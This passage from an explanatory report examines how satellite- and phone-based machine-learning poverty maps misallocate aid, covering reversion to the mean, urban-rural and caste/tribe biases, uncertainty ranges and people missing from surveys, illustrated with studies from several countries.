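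In some countries, the ability to tell urban from rural places accounts for most of the maps' accuracy. Aiken and colleagues used the same image features to predict wealth and, separately, only whether a place was urban, then compared both predictions with surveyed wealth. In Honduras, the rank correlation was 0.75 for the urban prediction and 0.82 for the wealth prediction. In Indonesia, the figures were 0.71 and 0.78. The gap was much larger in Kenya (0.55 and 0.77) and India (0.26 and 0.74), so the wealth model must have used other information there too.

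### Which areas lose aid

In eight countries, the simulated programme gave rural areas a share of aid that was about 1 to 5 percentage points too small. In the Philippines and the United States, the rural share was 2 to 3 points too large. The last column of the table shows whether the maps ranked rural places too high or too low on average.

| | Rural share of selected places, by survey | Rural share, by map | Difference in points | Rural places appear, on average |
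|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 97.4% | 92.4% | −4.9 | too rich |
| Colombia | 88.9% | 84.7% | −4.2 | too rich |
| Honduras | 99.7% | 96.3% | −3.5 | about right |
| Kenya | 90.9% | 87.6% | −3.3 | too rich |
| Nigeria | 93.1% | 90.7% | −2.4 | too poor |
| Mexico | 90.2% | 88.5% | −1.7 | too rich |
| Indonesia | 97.8% | 96.5% | −1.3 | about right |
| India | 100.0% | 99.3% | −0.7 | too rich |
| United States | 50.0% | 52.1% | +2.1 | too poor |
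| Philippines | 90.3% | 93.6% | +3.3 | too poor |

A difference of a few percentage points can be large for the smaller group. In the Philippines, the urban share of places fell from 9.7% to 6.4%, so poor urban areas lost about a third of their places. In Peru, the error was larger in percentage points, but rural areas lost only about 5% of their places.

The direction of the error also means little where nearly all the poorest places are rural. In Honduras and India, the rural share of the poorest places was above 99% in the survey data, so almost any confusion between urban and rural places had to lower it.

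Nigeria's results seem contradictory. The map made rural areas look poorer than they were, on average, which should have brought them more aid, but they got less. The likely explanation is that the average covers all rural places, while aid depends only on those near the bottom of the list. In an invented example with ten places, R stands for rural and U for urban, and the programme pays the two poorest:

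- True order, from poorest: **R R** R U R U R U R U
- Order on the map: **R U** R R R R R U U U

The average position of the rural places falls from 4.5 to 4.3, so they look slightly poorer. But the map makes the better-off rural places look poorer and puts an urban place among the poorest two, so the rural areas lose half their aid. The Nigerian data fit this explanation. When Aiken and colleagues averaged the rural share over all possible cut-offs, not just the poorest 20%, the shortfall shrank from 2.4 points to 0.7.

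An analyst who checked only the average rank error would have expected the map to benefit Nigeria's rural areas. Checking the errors near the programme's cut-off would avoid this mistake.

### Reversion to the mean

Aiken and colleagues propose two causes for these errors. One is reversion to the mean, the tendency of predictions to lie closer to the average than the true values do. A simple model shows how large the effect is. Let *y* be a place's true wealth, measured in standard deviations from the national average, and let *ŷ* be the prediction. Suppose both follow a normal distribution and the error *e* is unrelated to the prediction:

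*y = ŷ + e*

*R²* is the share of the variation in true wealth that the predictions explain. Since *y* has a variance of 1, *ŷ* has a variance of *R²*. The covariance of *y* and *ŷ* is also *R²*, because the error contributes nothing to it. For normal variables, the average prediction for places with true wealth *y* is the covariance divided by the variance of *y*, multiplied by *y*:

*average prediction = R² × y*

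With an *R²* of 0.5, the model will on average predict that a village 2 standard deviations below the national average is only 1 standard deviation below it. Predictions for such villages vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.5.

This error can occur even when the model is fitted well. Among the places that the model puts at −1, average true wealth is −1, and more extreme predictions would increase the squared error that fitting is meant to minimise. But a government that has promised to reach the furthest behind cares about the places that are truly at −2, and the map makes those look much better off.

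In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) trained satellite models on surveys of about 69,000 villages and neighbourhoods in 30 African countries. The models had an *R²* of about 0.75, so the formula implies that a difference of 10 points in true wealth would appear as 7.5 points in the predictions. The actual average was close, at 7.9 points. A report based on such a map would understate both the gap between rich and poor districts and the effect of any project that narrowed it.

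Reversion to the mean does not by itself change who gets aid when a programme pays the poorest fifth of places. If a model halved every place's distance from the average, the ranking would stay the same and the programme would make no mistakes. The harm is greater when a programme pays every place below a fixed wealth line. In the simple model, a fifth of places have true wealth below −0.84, but only 12% have predicted wealth below it, so the programme would leave much of its intended budget unspent.

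Reversion can also change how places rank if it shrinks some differences more than others. If it narrows the gap between town and countryside by half but the differences within each by only a fifth, some poor urban places will be ranked as poorer than rural places that are actually worse off.

### How reliance on urbanisation hides the urban poor

The other proposed cause is that the models rely too much on visible urbanisation. A crowded informal settlement has many roofs, roads and lights, which indicate wealth in most of the training data. If a model has learned little else about wealth, it will rate the settlement as rich because the surrounding city is rich.

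The two causes shift aid in opposite directions, even when maps are equally accurate overall. In the invented country below, half the places are urban and half are rural. Wealth is measured in standard deviations and is normally distributed within each group. The three imperfect maps each have a mean squared error of 0.5.

| | Gap between urban and rural averages | Spread within each group | Rural share of the poorest fifth |
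|---|---|---|---|
| True wealth | 1.2 | 0.80 | 92% |
| Map that blurs the gap | 0.6 | 0.64 | 80% |
| Map that relies on urbanisation | 1.2 | 0.37 | 100% |
| True wealth plus random noise | 1.2 | 1.07 | 85% |

The rural share of aid depends on the size of the urban-rural gap relative to the spread. When the gap shrinks more than the spread, as on the first map, some of the rural areas' aid goes to urban places. On the second map, the gap is correct but urban places all look much alike, so the poor ones don't stand out and get no aid.

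To distinguish the two causes, Aiken and colleagues used a version of the table's last row, adding random noise to each country's surveyed wealth until its mean squared error equalled the map's. Random noise makes rural areas look too rich, and in most countries it did so more strongly than the satellite maps. This suggests reliance on urbanisation partly offset reversion to the mean. In the Philippines and the United States, the noise and the maps produced errors in opposite directions, so something specific to satellite predictions, rather than general inaccuracy, must explain why urban areas lost aid there.

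Other evidence from the same study supports the explanation less. For each country, the researchers checked whether the rural share was lower in the splits where predictions varied less than true wealth, and higher in those where predicted wealth followed predicted urbanisation more closely. Most correlations were close to zero, with clear exceptions in Kenya for reversion to the mean (−0.31) and the United States for urbanisation (0.47).

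The strength of the link between wealth and urbanisation also does not fully explain the differences between countries. Aiken and colleagues expect the urban poor to lose out where the link is weak. The link is about as strong in Mexico as in the Philippines, with rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.53, but Mexico's rural areas got too little aid and the Philippines' got too much.

Data from within cities support the idea that signs of urbanisation are a poor guide to poverty there. *Learning Multidimensional Urban Poverty Representation with Satellite Imagery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two districts of Phnom Penh with similar levels of urbanisation but very different poverty rates. A third district has a similar poverty rate to one of these but is much more densely populated.

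Some kinds of deprivation are even harder to see in satellite images. The German broadcaster DW reports that a Stanford team's 2026 map of human development in Mexico drew on road density, building patterns and night-time light. These features indicated income and education, but health was harder to predict.

### Correcting the urban and rural errors

Aiken and colleagues tested two corrections. The first shifts the predictions for each group. If the model overestimates rural wealth by 0.3 on average in the training data, the analyst subtracts 0.3 from every rural prediction, and adjusts urban predictions the same way. This often brought the rural share closer to the correct figure, and raised *R²* by up to 0.02.

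Shifting the averages raised the rural share in every country. This increased the error in the Philippines and the United States, where the share was already too high, and in Mexico the share went from too low to too high. The same overshoot occurs in the invented country. Shifting the averages on the map that blurs the gap restores the gap to 1.2 but leaves the spread at 0.64, which is too narrow. As a result, the rural share rises from 80% to 96%, above the true 92%.

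The second correction gives each group its own cut-off. If 93% of the poorest fifth of places in the training data are rural, the programme makes 93% of its selections from the rural list and the rest from the urban list. In all ten countries, the resulting rural share was statistically indistinguishable from the correct one. Aiken and colleagues say this was to be expected because the training and test places came from the same survey and had similar distributions of wealth. A government that took the share from an old survey could be less sure it was right, particularly if many poor people had since moved to the cities.

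Both corrections failed in most countries when the researchers replaced the survey's urban and rural labels with labels predicted from the images. One likely reason is that the labels and the wealth predictions use the same features. If a poor settlement looks like a prosperous town, the wealth model will overestimate its wealth and the labelling model will classify it as urban, so the label adds no information that could correct the wealth estimate.

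True labels can also be hard to obtain. Countries define "urban" differently, and a yes-or-no label puts a market town and a capital city in the same category. Nakamura (2023) applied more consistent definitions to household surveys from 20 countries, and the results suggest that official definitions understate the urban share of sub-Saharan Africa's population. In Nigeria, surveyed wealth correlated more strongly with Aiken and colleagues' image-based predictions of urbanisation (0.72) than with the survey's official label (0.58). An official label may therefore be good enough to correct a group's average but too crude to identify poor places near the edge of a town.

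### Other ways to improve the maps

A simpler correction reverses the shrinkage for all places at once. Analysts compare predicted and true wealth in surveyed places that they did not use for training, and fit a line:

*ŷ = ky + m*

They then replace every prediction with *(ŷ − m)/k*. When *k* is 0.79, this increases all the differences between predictions by about a quarter. Pettersson and colleagues found that the method removed most of the bias in their simulated estimates of how much projects raise wealth. It cannot improve a programme that pays the lowest-ranked places, because it does not change the ranking. It could help a programme with a fixed poverty line, but it would magnify the random errors along with the real differences.

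Analysts can also change how the model learns by adding a training penalty for the fifth of the wealth distribution where the average error is largest. In the African data, this almost eliminated the shrinkage, but *R²* fell from about 0.75 to between 0.67 and 0.70. Pettersson and colleagues judged the methods mainly by how well they recovered regional averages and the effects of aid projects. They did not test whether the retrained model would direct more aid to the poorest villages.

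More informative inputs could reduce both reversion to the mean and reliance on urbanisation. Park and colleagues tried this for districts of Phnom Penh, Dhaka and Cape Town. Their model estimates how far people live from hospitals, schools, banks and town halls, uses average building size as a sign of housing conditions, and reduces the influence of lights from factories and other places where few people live. Using this model instead of one trained on night-time lights raised *R²* from 0.44 to 0.49 in Phnom Penh, from 0.30 to 0.32 in Dhaka and from 0.59 to 0.61 in Cape Town.

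These gains are modest, and they concern the number of poor people in each district, not the poverty rate. A model can predict that number partly from population size. The number is useful for planning how much aid to send, but predicting it accurately doesn't show how well the model would identify a small, very poor district.

Larger models have also improved national accuracy. *Platonic Representations for Poverty Mapping* (Murugaboopathy, Jerzak and Daoud, 2026) combined satellite images with descriptions of each place that a language model wrote from its location and the year. Adding the text raised *R²* for African neighbourhoods from 0.63 to 0.77. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) first trained a model on three million pairs of images, each showing the same place in different seasons, to teach it to ignore seasonal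 changes such as crop growth. After further training on survey data, the model reached an average *R²* of 0.66 in Kenya, Nigeria and Bangladesh.

Under the formula for reversion to the mean, predictions shrink less toward the mean when *R²* is higher. But these overall scores combine differences between town and countryside with differences within each, so a model could score highly and still miss the urban poor. Developers could show whether this happens by publishing recall separately for the poorest urban places and the poorest rural places.

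### When the rural share is right but the places are wrong

A programme can give rural areas the right share of aid and still choose the wrong ones. Suppose a programme can aid 100 places, and 93 of the country's 100 poorest places are rural. With separate rural and urban cut-offs, it selects 93 rural places and 7 urban ones, so the rural share is correct. But if recall is 60% in rural areas, it reaches only about 56 of the 93 poorest rural places and aids 37 others that are better off. Aiken and colleagues judged the separate cut-offs by the rural share, so their results show that the method balances aid between the two groups, not that it finds the poorest places within them.

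The share also gives a municipality of 2,000 residents the same weight as one of 200,000, so a small error in the share of urban places could leave out many people. It does not reflect how poor the missed places are, either. In the simple model of reversion to the mean, a place 2 standard deviations below average has about a 79% chance of being among the fifth with the lowest predictions. A programme targeting that fifth would therefore miss about one in five places at that level of poverty, and correcting the rural share would not necessarily include them.

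The tests may also be optimistic for areas without surveys. Aiken and colleagues chose their test places at random, so many were probably close to places used for training. They argue that this reflects how governments use the maps, since surveys normally cover every region. Random selection is less realistic where conflict keeps interviewers out of a whole province, or where a country has no recent survey. When Murugaboopathy and colleagues tested their image-only model on countries it had not been trained on, *R²* fell from 0.63 to 0.45.

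### Caste and tribe in India

A map that treats urban and rural areas equally may still be unfair to social groups within them. In *Under the Radar*, Kondmann and Zhu (2021) looked for such unfairness in India, whose constitution recognises scheduled castes, groups once treated as "untouchable", and scheduled tribes, the indigenous communities. Both have long faced discrimination and are poorer on average than the rest of the population.

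Kondmann and Zhu predicted poverty rates for Indian villages from their coordinates and the brightness of their lights at night. They used a linear regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Their data covered 525,255 villages, and they tested the models in states left out of the training data.

To measure bias, the researchers paired each village that had an above-median share of people from a scheduled tribe with one that had a below-median share but nearly the same location, population, electrification and true poverty rate. They then compared the models' errors, and did the same for scheduled castes.

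Matching villages on true poverty separates bias against a group from reversion to the mean. Any model of this kind tends to underestimate poverty in very poor villages, so a simple comparison would show large errors for any very poor community. Reversion should affect both villages in a matched pair about equally, so any remaining difference must have another source.

| Predicted poverty rate compared with matched villages | Linear regression | Random forest |
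|---|---|---|
| Villages with more people from scheduled tribes | +1.1 points | +1.2 points |
| Villages with more people from scheduled castes | −0.3 points | −0.4 points |

The average poverty rate was 35%. A programme that relied on these predictions would slightly favour the tribal villages over other equally poor villages, and slightly disadvantage villages with many people from scheduled castes.

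Kondmann and Zhu suggest that tribal villages are darker than others at the same level of poverty because governments have invested less in their infrastructure. If so, past neglect would make these villages more likely to receive aid. People from scheduled castes are spread more evenly across villages, and the researchers think light from wealthier neighbours may make their villages appear richer. They did not test either explanation.

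The differences are small, and the models were weak, with an *R²* of 0.19 for the linear regression and 0.32 for the random forest. More accurate modern maps might have smaller biases, or different ones. The "above-median" group also combines villages with many residents from scheduled tribes and villages with only a few, because more than half of Indian villages have none. A village where nearly everyone belongs to a scheduled tribe could therefore have a much larger error than the group's average.

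The village poverty rates used as the reference add further uncertainty because they are themselves estimates based on household assets. But the audit shows that a model can produce different errors for two social groups even without data on caste or tribe. Group cut-offs could be a remedy only where officials know the make-up of each village. India's census records this information, but many other countries' censuses do not.

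### Using a map's uncertainty

All these corrections still give each place a single number, which hides how uncertain the estimate is. Tan and colleagues list measuring uncertainty among the persistent challenges in poverty mapping. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) addressed this by giving each place a range of likely values and sending interviewers where the range was too wide to support a decision.

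They trained a model on satellite images of about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. For each neighbourhood, it predicts a low value and a high value of an asset index that runs from 0 to 100, with the aim that the true value should lie between them 90% of the time. The researchers then adjusted the ranges with a method called conformal prediction:

1. They set aside surveyed neighbourhoods that the model had not used in training.
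2. They measured how far each true value lay outside its predicted range, or how far inside.
3. They sorted these distances and found the adjustment that would have made the ranges contain 90% of the true values.
4. They applied the same adjustment to the range for every new neighbourhood.

If new neighbourhoods resemble the ones set aside, the adjusted ranges will contain the true value 90% of the time on average, even if the underlying model is flawed.

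Although the model's *R²* was 0.75, near the top of published results, half of the ranges were at least 28.7 points wide. A range of that width centred on the average neighbourhood runs from 18.1 to 46.8. It covers about 40% of the neighbourhoods in the data, from those where households have basic floors and few possessions to those where they have televisions and refrigerators.

Errors of this size matter when officials apply a poverty line. With the line at 20 points, the model's single best estimates put 20% of the truly poor neighbourhoods above it and 13% of the others below it. The researchers then allowed the method to return "indeterminate" and calibrated it separately on neighbourhoods above and below the line. This reduced both error rates to 5%, but the method could classify only 69% of neighbourhoods.

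#### Deciding where to send interviewers

For aid programmes, Pettersson and colleagues turned this into a procedure for spending a fixed budget. Officials first choose the largest share of eligible neighbourhoods they are willing to miss. The programme then excludes places very likely to be above the line, pays those very likely to be below it, and surveys the rest before deciding. The procedure sets the boundary between paying and surveying so that each eligible neighbourhood gets as much money as possible.

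In simulations of 17 African countries, with the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods eligible in each, this approach delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood on average than paying everyone, surveying everyone or using the standard conformal ranges. This held whether officials would accept missing none of the eligible neighbourhoods or up to 30% of them.

The simulation made full surveys look especially bad because its budget equalled the cost of surveying every neighbourhood, which would leave no money for aid. With a budget ten times as large, a full survey would use a tenth of the money and direct all the rest to eligible neighbourhoods, which would be hard to improve on with any map. Pettersson and colleagues cite evidence that finding eligible people can cost about as much as the aid needed to lift everyone out of poverty, but the best mix of maps and surveys will depend on each programme's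 costs.

A limit on missed neighbourhoods comes closer to the Leave No One Behind pledge than a high *R²* does, because officials have to state openly how many eligible places they are prepared to leave out. However, the limit applies to the country as a whole, not to each group. If a tenth of eligible neighbourhoods are urban and the limit is 5%, the programme could miss half of the eligible urban neighbourhoods and still comply, as long as it found all the rural ones.

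That risk is realistic. When the researchers mapped the procedure's decisions, it tended to pay poorer rural areas directly, send interviewers to smaller cities, and withhold aid from dense urban centres without a survey. A model that relies on visible urbanisation is most likely to miss poor neighbourhoods in those centres. Calibrating the ranges separately for urban and rural neighbourhoods could enforce the limit in both, if recent surveys cover enough of each. Pettersson and colleagues suggest this kind of extension but have not tested it.

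The procedure also treats every eligible neighbourhood as equally important, so the limit does not prioritise those furthest behind. Pettersson and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no eligibility test with a measure of how much aid would help each neighbourhood. Interviewers would then go first to the neighbourhoods where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

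## People and hardships missing from the data

Sending interviewers to the neighbourhoods where a map is least certain helps only the people whom the interviewers record when they get there. Recall has the same limit, because it compares predictions with the survey answers of people who are in the survey. It can hide three kinds of failure:

- **Absence:** a person is in no survey, registry or phone record, so the model never scores them and no test counts them as missed.
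- **A mismatched measure:** a person is in the data, but the reference measure does not record the hardship they face, so they appear comfortable.
- **Unfamiliar cases:** a person or place differs from those the model learned from, and the test includes too few similar cases to reveal the errors.

When poor people are missing from the data, as those without phones were in rural Togo, a programme can reach a much smaller share of the poor without any change in the model's published recall.

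### People outside household surveys

The surveys used to train poverty models draw their samples from lists of private households. *Missing Millions and Measuring Development Progress* (Carr-Hill) points out that this design leaves out homeless people, people in institutions, and mobile groups such as nomads. Surveys also tend to under-represent slum residents and people in insecure areas or in fragile or divided households. Carr-Hill estimates that 250 million people are missing worldwide. *Exclusion in household surveys* (Chávez Villegas and Samman, 2015) puts the figure at 300 to 350 million, but it draws on the same research, so the two estimates are not independent. It also cites separate estimates of at least 100 million homeless people, 20 million in hospitals or care homes and 10 million in prison.

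Counts of homeless people depend heavily on the definition. Bangladesh counted only people with no permanent dwelling and found about 32,000 in 1999, or 0.02% of its population. Egypt included people living in shacks, on rooftops and in cemeteries, and its 1996 count was 8.1 million, or 12%.

Censuses sometimes leave out marginalised groups for political ends, and Chávez Villegas and Samman cite Myanmar, Afghanistan and India as recent cases. Surveys usually take their samples from the census, so they repeat the omission. Censuses can also undercount slums by a wide margin. In Kibera, a large slum in Nairobi, careful studies found 18–59% more people than the national census did, according to *Improving household surveys and use of data to address health inequities*.

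Even a well-run survey can overlook people who live in the areas it covers. Survey staff normally list the households in a sample of census areas, and interviewers return weeks or months later to about 20 households in each. By then, some people have moved. *Addressing Unintentional Exclusion of Vulnerable and Mobile Households in Traditional Surveys* (Thomson, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of a different method in Kathmandu, Dhaka and Hanoi. Survey teams listed and interviewed everyone in a very small area on the same day. They also counted live-in servants as separate households, and included people sleeping in the street or living in hostels.

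The standard definition of a household would have excluded about 10% of the households in the study. In Kathmandu, it would have excluded 47% of adults living alone but fewer than 1% of nuclear families. The new method was also cheaper there, at $45 per household instead of $59.

It is less clear that the excluded households were poorer. In Kathmandu, the standard definition would have dropped 5.7% of poor households and 5.2% of the others. The gaps were wider in Dhaka and Hanoi, but neither was statistically significant. The new method also recorded fewer people living in shacks and tents than the standard one. In all three cities, residents seemed to avoid mentioning neighbours without a formal lease or mortgage, presumably because they feared evictions or fines.

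#### People who do not answer

Some people in a survey sample don't report their income. *Predicting Poverty with Missing Incomes* (Verme, 2023) cites evidence from several countries that the poorest and the richest are the least likely to answer. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 households are poor, and 60% of the poor and 80% of the others answer. The survey then has incomes for 180 poor households and 560 others, so the poverty rate appears to be 24% instead of 30%.

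Statisticians can correct this by giving each household a weight of 1 divided by its probability of answering:

*180 ÷ 0.6 = 300 poor households, and 560 ÷ 0.8 = 700 others*

They rarely know these probabilities exactly, and no weight can correct for the absence of a group whose probability of being in the survey is zero.

Verme notes that studies of proxy means tests rarely discuss missing data properly. Verme removed incomes from a complete dataset in various patterns and tested how well different models predicted poverty. No model was always best, but logistic regression and random forests performed better than the others.

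Surveys are becoming scarcer. The Demographic and Health Surveys, which supply the asset indices for many poverty maps, lost their US funding in January 2025. Abdel Ghany (2026) reports in *Written evidence* to a committee of the UK parliament that the loss affected about 60 planned surveys. Emergency grants from two foundations keep the existing data available until June 2028 and pay for interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 countries.

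### Gaps in registries and phone records

Guven and colleagues explain that social registries that rely on occasional mass surveys are closed to new households between rounds. According to a World Bank blog post, governments in the Sahel typically wait three years or more between rounds. The post also cites an estimate that about 30% of people in sub-Saharan Africa move into or out of poverty between household surveys. A family that loses its livelihood just after a round could wait years to be considered for aid.

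Sahel governments also often fix in advance how many households they will register. If 60% of a village's households are poor and the quota is 40%, at least a third of the poor households cannot enter the registry, no matter how accurately a model later ranks the registered households.

Phone records leave out people who do not own a phone, including about 385 million women in low- and middle-income countries, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Report*, which summarises research by the mobile operators' trade association. Women are 7% less likely than men to own a mobile phone, and this gap has barely changed in nine years. The share of women who own one rose from 71% in 2017 to 83% in 2024, according to the GSMA. As more people buy phones, those who still have none may be increasingly unlike the subscribers whose records analysts use to train and test their models.

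Sharing a phone is common in India, Pakistan and Ethiopia. If three poor adults use one SIM card, their combined calls may look like those of a single, better-off subscriber.

### The Sri Lankan study: assets and consumption

Being in the data does not help people if the reference measure does not record their hardship. The September 2026 study *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* shows how large this problem can be. Its authors, most of them at the research organisation LIRNEasia, ranked Sri Lanka's 13,985 Grama Niladhari divisions, the country's smallest administrative units, from poorest to richest.

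They took their reference measure from the 2012 census. Starting with 109 variables on housing, utilities, sanitation, possessions and population, they removed the redundant ones and combined the rest into an asset index. They then tried to predict the index from 2013 data of three kinds:

- call records from two mobile operators
- satellite and map data, such as night lights, rainfall and distance to roads
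- 128 features that a neural network extracted from satellite images

The researchers' main model was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. It estimated the probability that a division's index was below a fixed threshold, as it was in 1,925 divisions, or 14%. They trained the model on 80% of the country's 331 sub-districts, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times with different splits.

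The model found 83% of the poorest quarter of divisions. Ranking divisions by how dark they were at night found 45%, and random selection would have found 25%. A model combining satellite, map and phone data found 86% of the 25 poorest sub-districts, compared with 69% for satellite and map data alone and 67% for phone data alone. The combined model was much weaker at finding the very poorest places, identifying 55% of the 100 poorest divisions.

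#### How well the index matches consumption

All these scores measure agreement with the asset index. The researchers checked how well the index reflected consumption poverty by comparing it with official estimates for the 331 sub-districts. Only 17 of the 25 poorest sub-districts by consumption were also among the 25 poorest by the index, so a model that reproduced the index perfectly would miss the other eight.

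The researchers did not compare the model's predictions directly with consumption, and multiplying the two recall figures would not give the answer. Suppose a map finds 21 of the 25 poorest sub-districts by the index:

- At worst, the four it misses are all among the 17 that are also poorest by consumption, and its four wrong choices are not poor by either measure. It then finds 13 of the 25 poorest by consumption.
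- At best, it finds all 17, and its four wrong choices happen to be among the eight that the index overlooks. It then finds 21.

Recall for consumption poverty could therefore be anywhere from 52% to 84%.

Consumption is also an imperfect standard. The official figures are estimates that combine the census with a household survey, and errors in them may explain some of the disagreement between consumption and assets. The two measures also describe different hardships, since a family can own a solid house and still run out of food after losing a job. The better reference measure depends on the programme, with consumption more relevant to food aid and assets to a housing scheme.

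#### No poor areas in the cities

All 1,925 divisions below the threshold were rural. The researchers stress that this does not mean Sri Lanka's cities have no poverty. The index may miss urban poverty because it is based partly on utilities and housing quality, so places with urban services score high even if many residents can barely afford food and rent. Averages for whole divisions can also hide poor households that live near rich ones.

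A fairness test would not reveal the problem. The urban exclusion error rate is the number of poor urban divisions missed, divided by the total number of poor urban divisions. Here both numbers would be zero, so the rate would be undefined. To test for urban exclusion, an analyst would need a different reference measure that captures deprivation within cities.

### Places unlike those in the training data

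The same study examined divisions that were much richer or poorer than their surroundings. For each division, the researchers calculated:

*isolation = | its asset index − the average index of its eight nearest neighbours |*

Prediction errors were 10.8% larger in the most isolated third of divisions than in the least isolated third. This fits the idea that satellite data change gradually across a landscape and blur sharp local contrasts. But the overall relationship between isolation and error was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.08. The measure also combines poor enclaves with rich ones and doesn't show how often a poor enclave would lose aid.

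The researchers tried to correct the errors by giving the model information on how each division's satellite and map data differed from its neighbours', but recall rose by less than 0.2 percentage points. Officials also cannot use the isolation measure as a warning, because calculating it requires the true asset index.

Distance from the training data had a much larger effect. The table shows recall for the poorest quarter of divisions when the researchers held different areas out of training. For provinces, the poorest quarter means the poorest quarter of divisions within each province.

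| Held out of training | Recall |
|---|---|
| Divisions chosen at random | 87% |
| Whole sub-districts | 83% |
| Western Province | 94% |
| Southern Province | 81% |
| North Central Province | 59% |
| Uva Province | 58% |
| Northern Province | 46% |

Holding out whole sub-districts removes part of the advantage a model gets from being tested near its training areas, though adjacent sub-districts can still be alike. The 46% for conflict-affected Northern Province is closer to what a government could expect if fighting had kept interviewers out of an entire region.

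Even these scores may be too high, because the researchers could not confirm that the neural network had been trained without data from the test areas. The data are also more than a decade old, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model would work in Sri Lanka today.

### How households respond to eligibility rules

A model can also become less accurate because people react to it. It is trained on data from households that had no reason to think their answers or jobs would affect their benefits. Once a programme uses this information to select recipients, people may change their answers or jobs.

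Pritadrajati studied the cash transfers that Indonesia paid in 2005, 2008 and 2013 to compensate households for cuts in fuel subsidies. In the year after the later programmes, employment fell by about 2% relative to its average, and formal employment by about 8%. Recipients were less likely to take up formal jobs, but not significantly more likely to leave them. The effects were short-lived.

Payments did not fall as earnings rose, so recipients had no immediate reason to avoid formal work. Pritadrajati suggests that they worried about qualifying for future rounds, because the later programmes ranked households partly by employment status and occupation, and a formal job makes income visible to the government. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since households may not have known how the ranking worked. Evidence from Uruguay supports it, as formal employment also fell there under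 a programme that explicitly tied eligibility to registered earnings.

Cash itself does not seem to be the cause. A review of seven randomised trials in six countries found no systematic evidence that transfers discourage adults from working.

Nobody knows whether machine learning would make these reactions stronger or weaker. A household cannot easily adapt to a formula it does not understand, but uncertainty could make it avoid any change that might look like prosperity. Frequent reassessment would help officials notice when a family has just lost its income, but it would also give families near the cut-off more reason to stay out of formal work. A family that does so leaves fewer official records, so the next model has less data about it.

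### Choosing whom to survey

If models fail on unfamiliar cases, an obvious remedy is to interview more people like those the model gets wrong. Soman, Aiken and colleagues (2022), in *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?*, tested this with phone records and survey data for 4,595 households in Togo. They set aside a quarter of the households for testing and pretended that they had not yet interviewed the rest. They then added households in rounds, retrained the model after each, and used the results to decide whom to favour next:

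- One strategy favoured households on which the model's decision trees disagreed most.
- Another favoured households whose estimated probability of being poor was close to 50%.
- Three more favoured regions where the model had low accuracy, large errors or too few people selected for aid.

In 50 simulations of each strategy, none was appreciably better than choosing households at random. The first strategy raised precision by about 1% but lowered recall. Fairness between regions hardly changed on any of three measures: accuracy in the worst-served region, the largest regional error, and the total gap between regions' selection rates and poverty rates.

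The experiment is strong evidence against replacing a good random survey with a more elaborate one. It provides less evidence about people missing from the data. Every household in the simulation had already taken part in a national survey and had phone records, so no strategy could add anyone from outside that group.

Later work considers surveys that are not spread across the country to begin with. Togo's agriculture ministry, for example, interviews only 2,000 households a year, in clusters, and wants to use the data to train a satellite model. Betti, Sanni and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping on a Budget*, looked for the best places to add interviews when distant regions cost more to reach. Their main method chooses the sample that minimises a penalty:

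*penalty = ½ Σ (γ_g / √n_g) + ½ (1 / √n)*

Here *γ_g* is group *g*'s share of the population, *n_g* is the number of interviews in that group, and *n* is the total. The groups can be regions, or sets of places that look alike in satellite images. Because of the square root, each extra interview in a group helps less than the one before.

Suppose a country has two equally populous regions. A survey with 190 interviews in one region and 10 in the other has a penalty of 0.133. A survey with 60 interviews in each region has a penalty of 0.110, so a model trained on it should be better, even though it has 80 fewer interviews.

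In a simulation with Indian consumption data, the initial clustered survey gave an average *R²* of 0.13. Spending another 2,000 cost units on more clusters in the same states raised it to 0.18, compared with 0.29 for randomly chosen clusters across the country and 0.33 for a sample balanced between states. With half that budget, however, random clusters did best. The differences between methods were often small compared with the variation between repeated runs, so the safest conclusion is that spreading interviews out is worth the travel costs. The Togo test used soil data rather than poverty data, and Betti and colleagues measured overall accuracy, not recall for the poorest places.

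Neither approach reaches people without homes or phones. Survey teams need different methods for them, such as visits to shelters and institutions or the same-day listing that Thomson and colleagues tried.

### Measuring several kinds of deprivation

A second reference measure can reveal hardships that the first one misses. Tan and colleagues describe four ways of defining poverty: by income or consumption, by what people can do and be, by their exclusion from society, and by what poor people consider poverty to be. Different people can count as poor under each definition. *The mis-measurement of extreme global poverty*, a case study of Pacific islands, found that different measures of income and deprivation identified different groups of children, who may need different kinds of help.

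Using several measures raises the question of how to combine them. Suppose a survey records low consumption, unsafe water and lack of schooling, each of which affects 20% of people, and that having one makes no difference to the chance of having another:

| Rule for counting a person as deprived | Share of population |
|---|---|
| At least one hardship | 49% |
| At least two | 10% |
| All three | 1% |

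In practice, hardships tend to occur together, so the shares would be closer to each other. The choice of rule still matters a lot. The first rule includes everyone with a recorded hardship but does little to identify those furthest behind. The last rule could miss someone who is starving but went to school.

Researchers could instead keep the measures separate and report recall for each. A government could then see, for example, that a map identifies most places where people have few assets but misses many where people lack food. This requires surveying the same households on every measure. In the Pacific study, the data on budgets and on deprivation came from different surveys that the researchers could not reliably link.

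### Letting people apply or be nominated

People missing from every database can still register themselves, or someone else can refer them. Brazil's Active Search programme sends trained staff into communities to find poor families and add them to the national registry. The World Bank recommends combining this kind of outreach with frequently updated registries. Registration can also be fast. In Lebanon, half the population signed up for the digital registry in its first two months.

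Applying is harder for people who cannot read, have no phone or live far from an office, as the low registration rates in rural Togo showed. Nomination avoids some of these barriers but gives power to the people who nominate. A vice mayor in Rwanda told the World Bank that officials used to choose beneficiaries based on "local leaders' opinions or hearsay", which led to complaints. Rwanda has since moved to a digital registry that covers 13.8 million people. The World Bank, which supported the new system, credits the earlier community-based classification with building trust.

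A programme can use both local knowledge and a model. Teachers, health workers or neighbours could nominate people for an interview without deciding who gets paid. The programme could then rank nominees and registered households by the same rule. A biased local leader could still leave someone out, so people should also be able to apply directly.

### Recording group membership and protecting people

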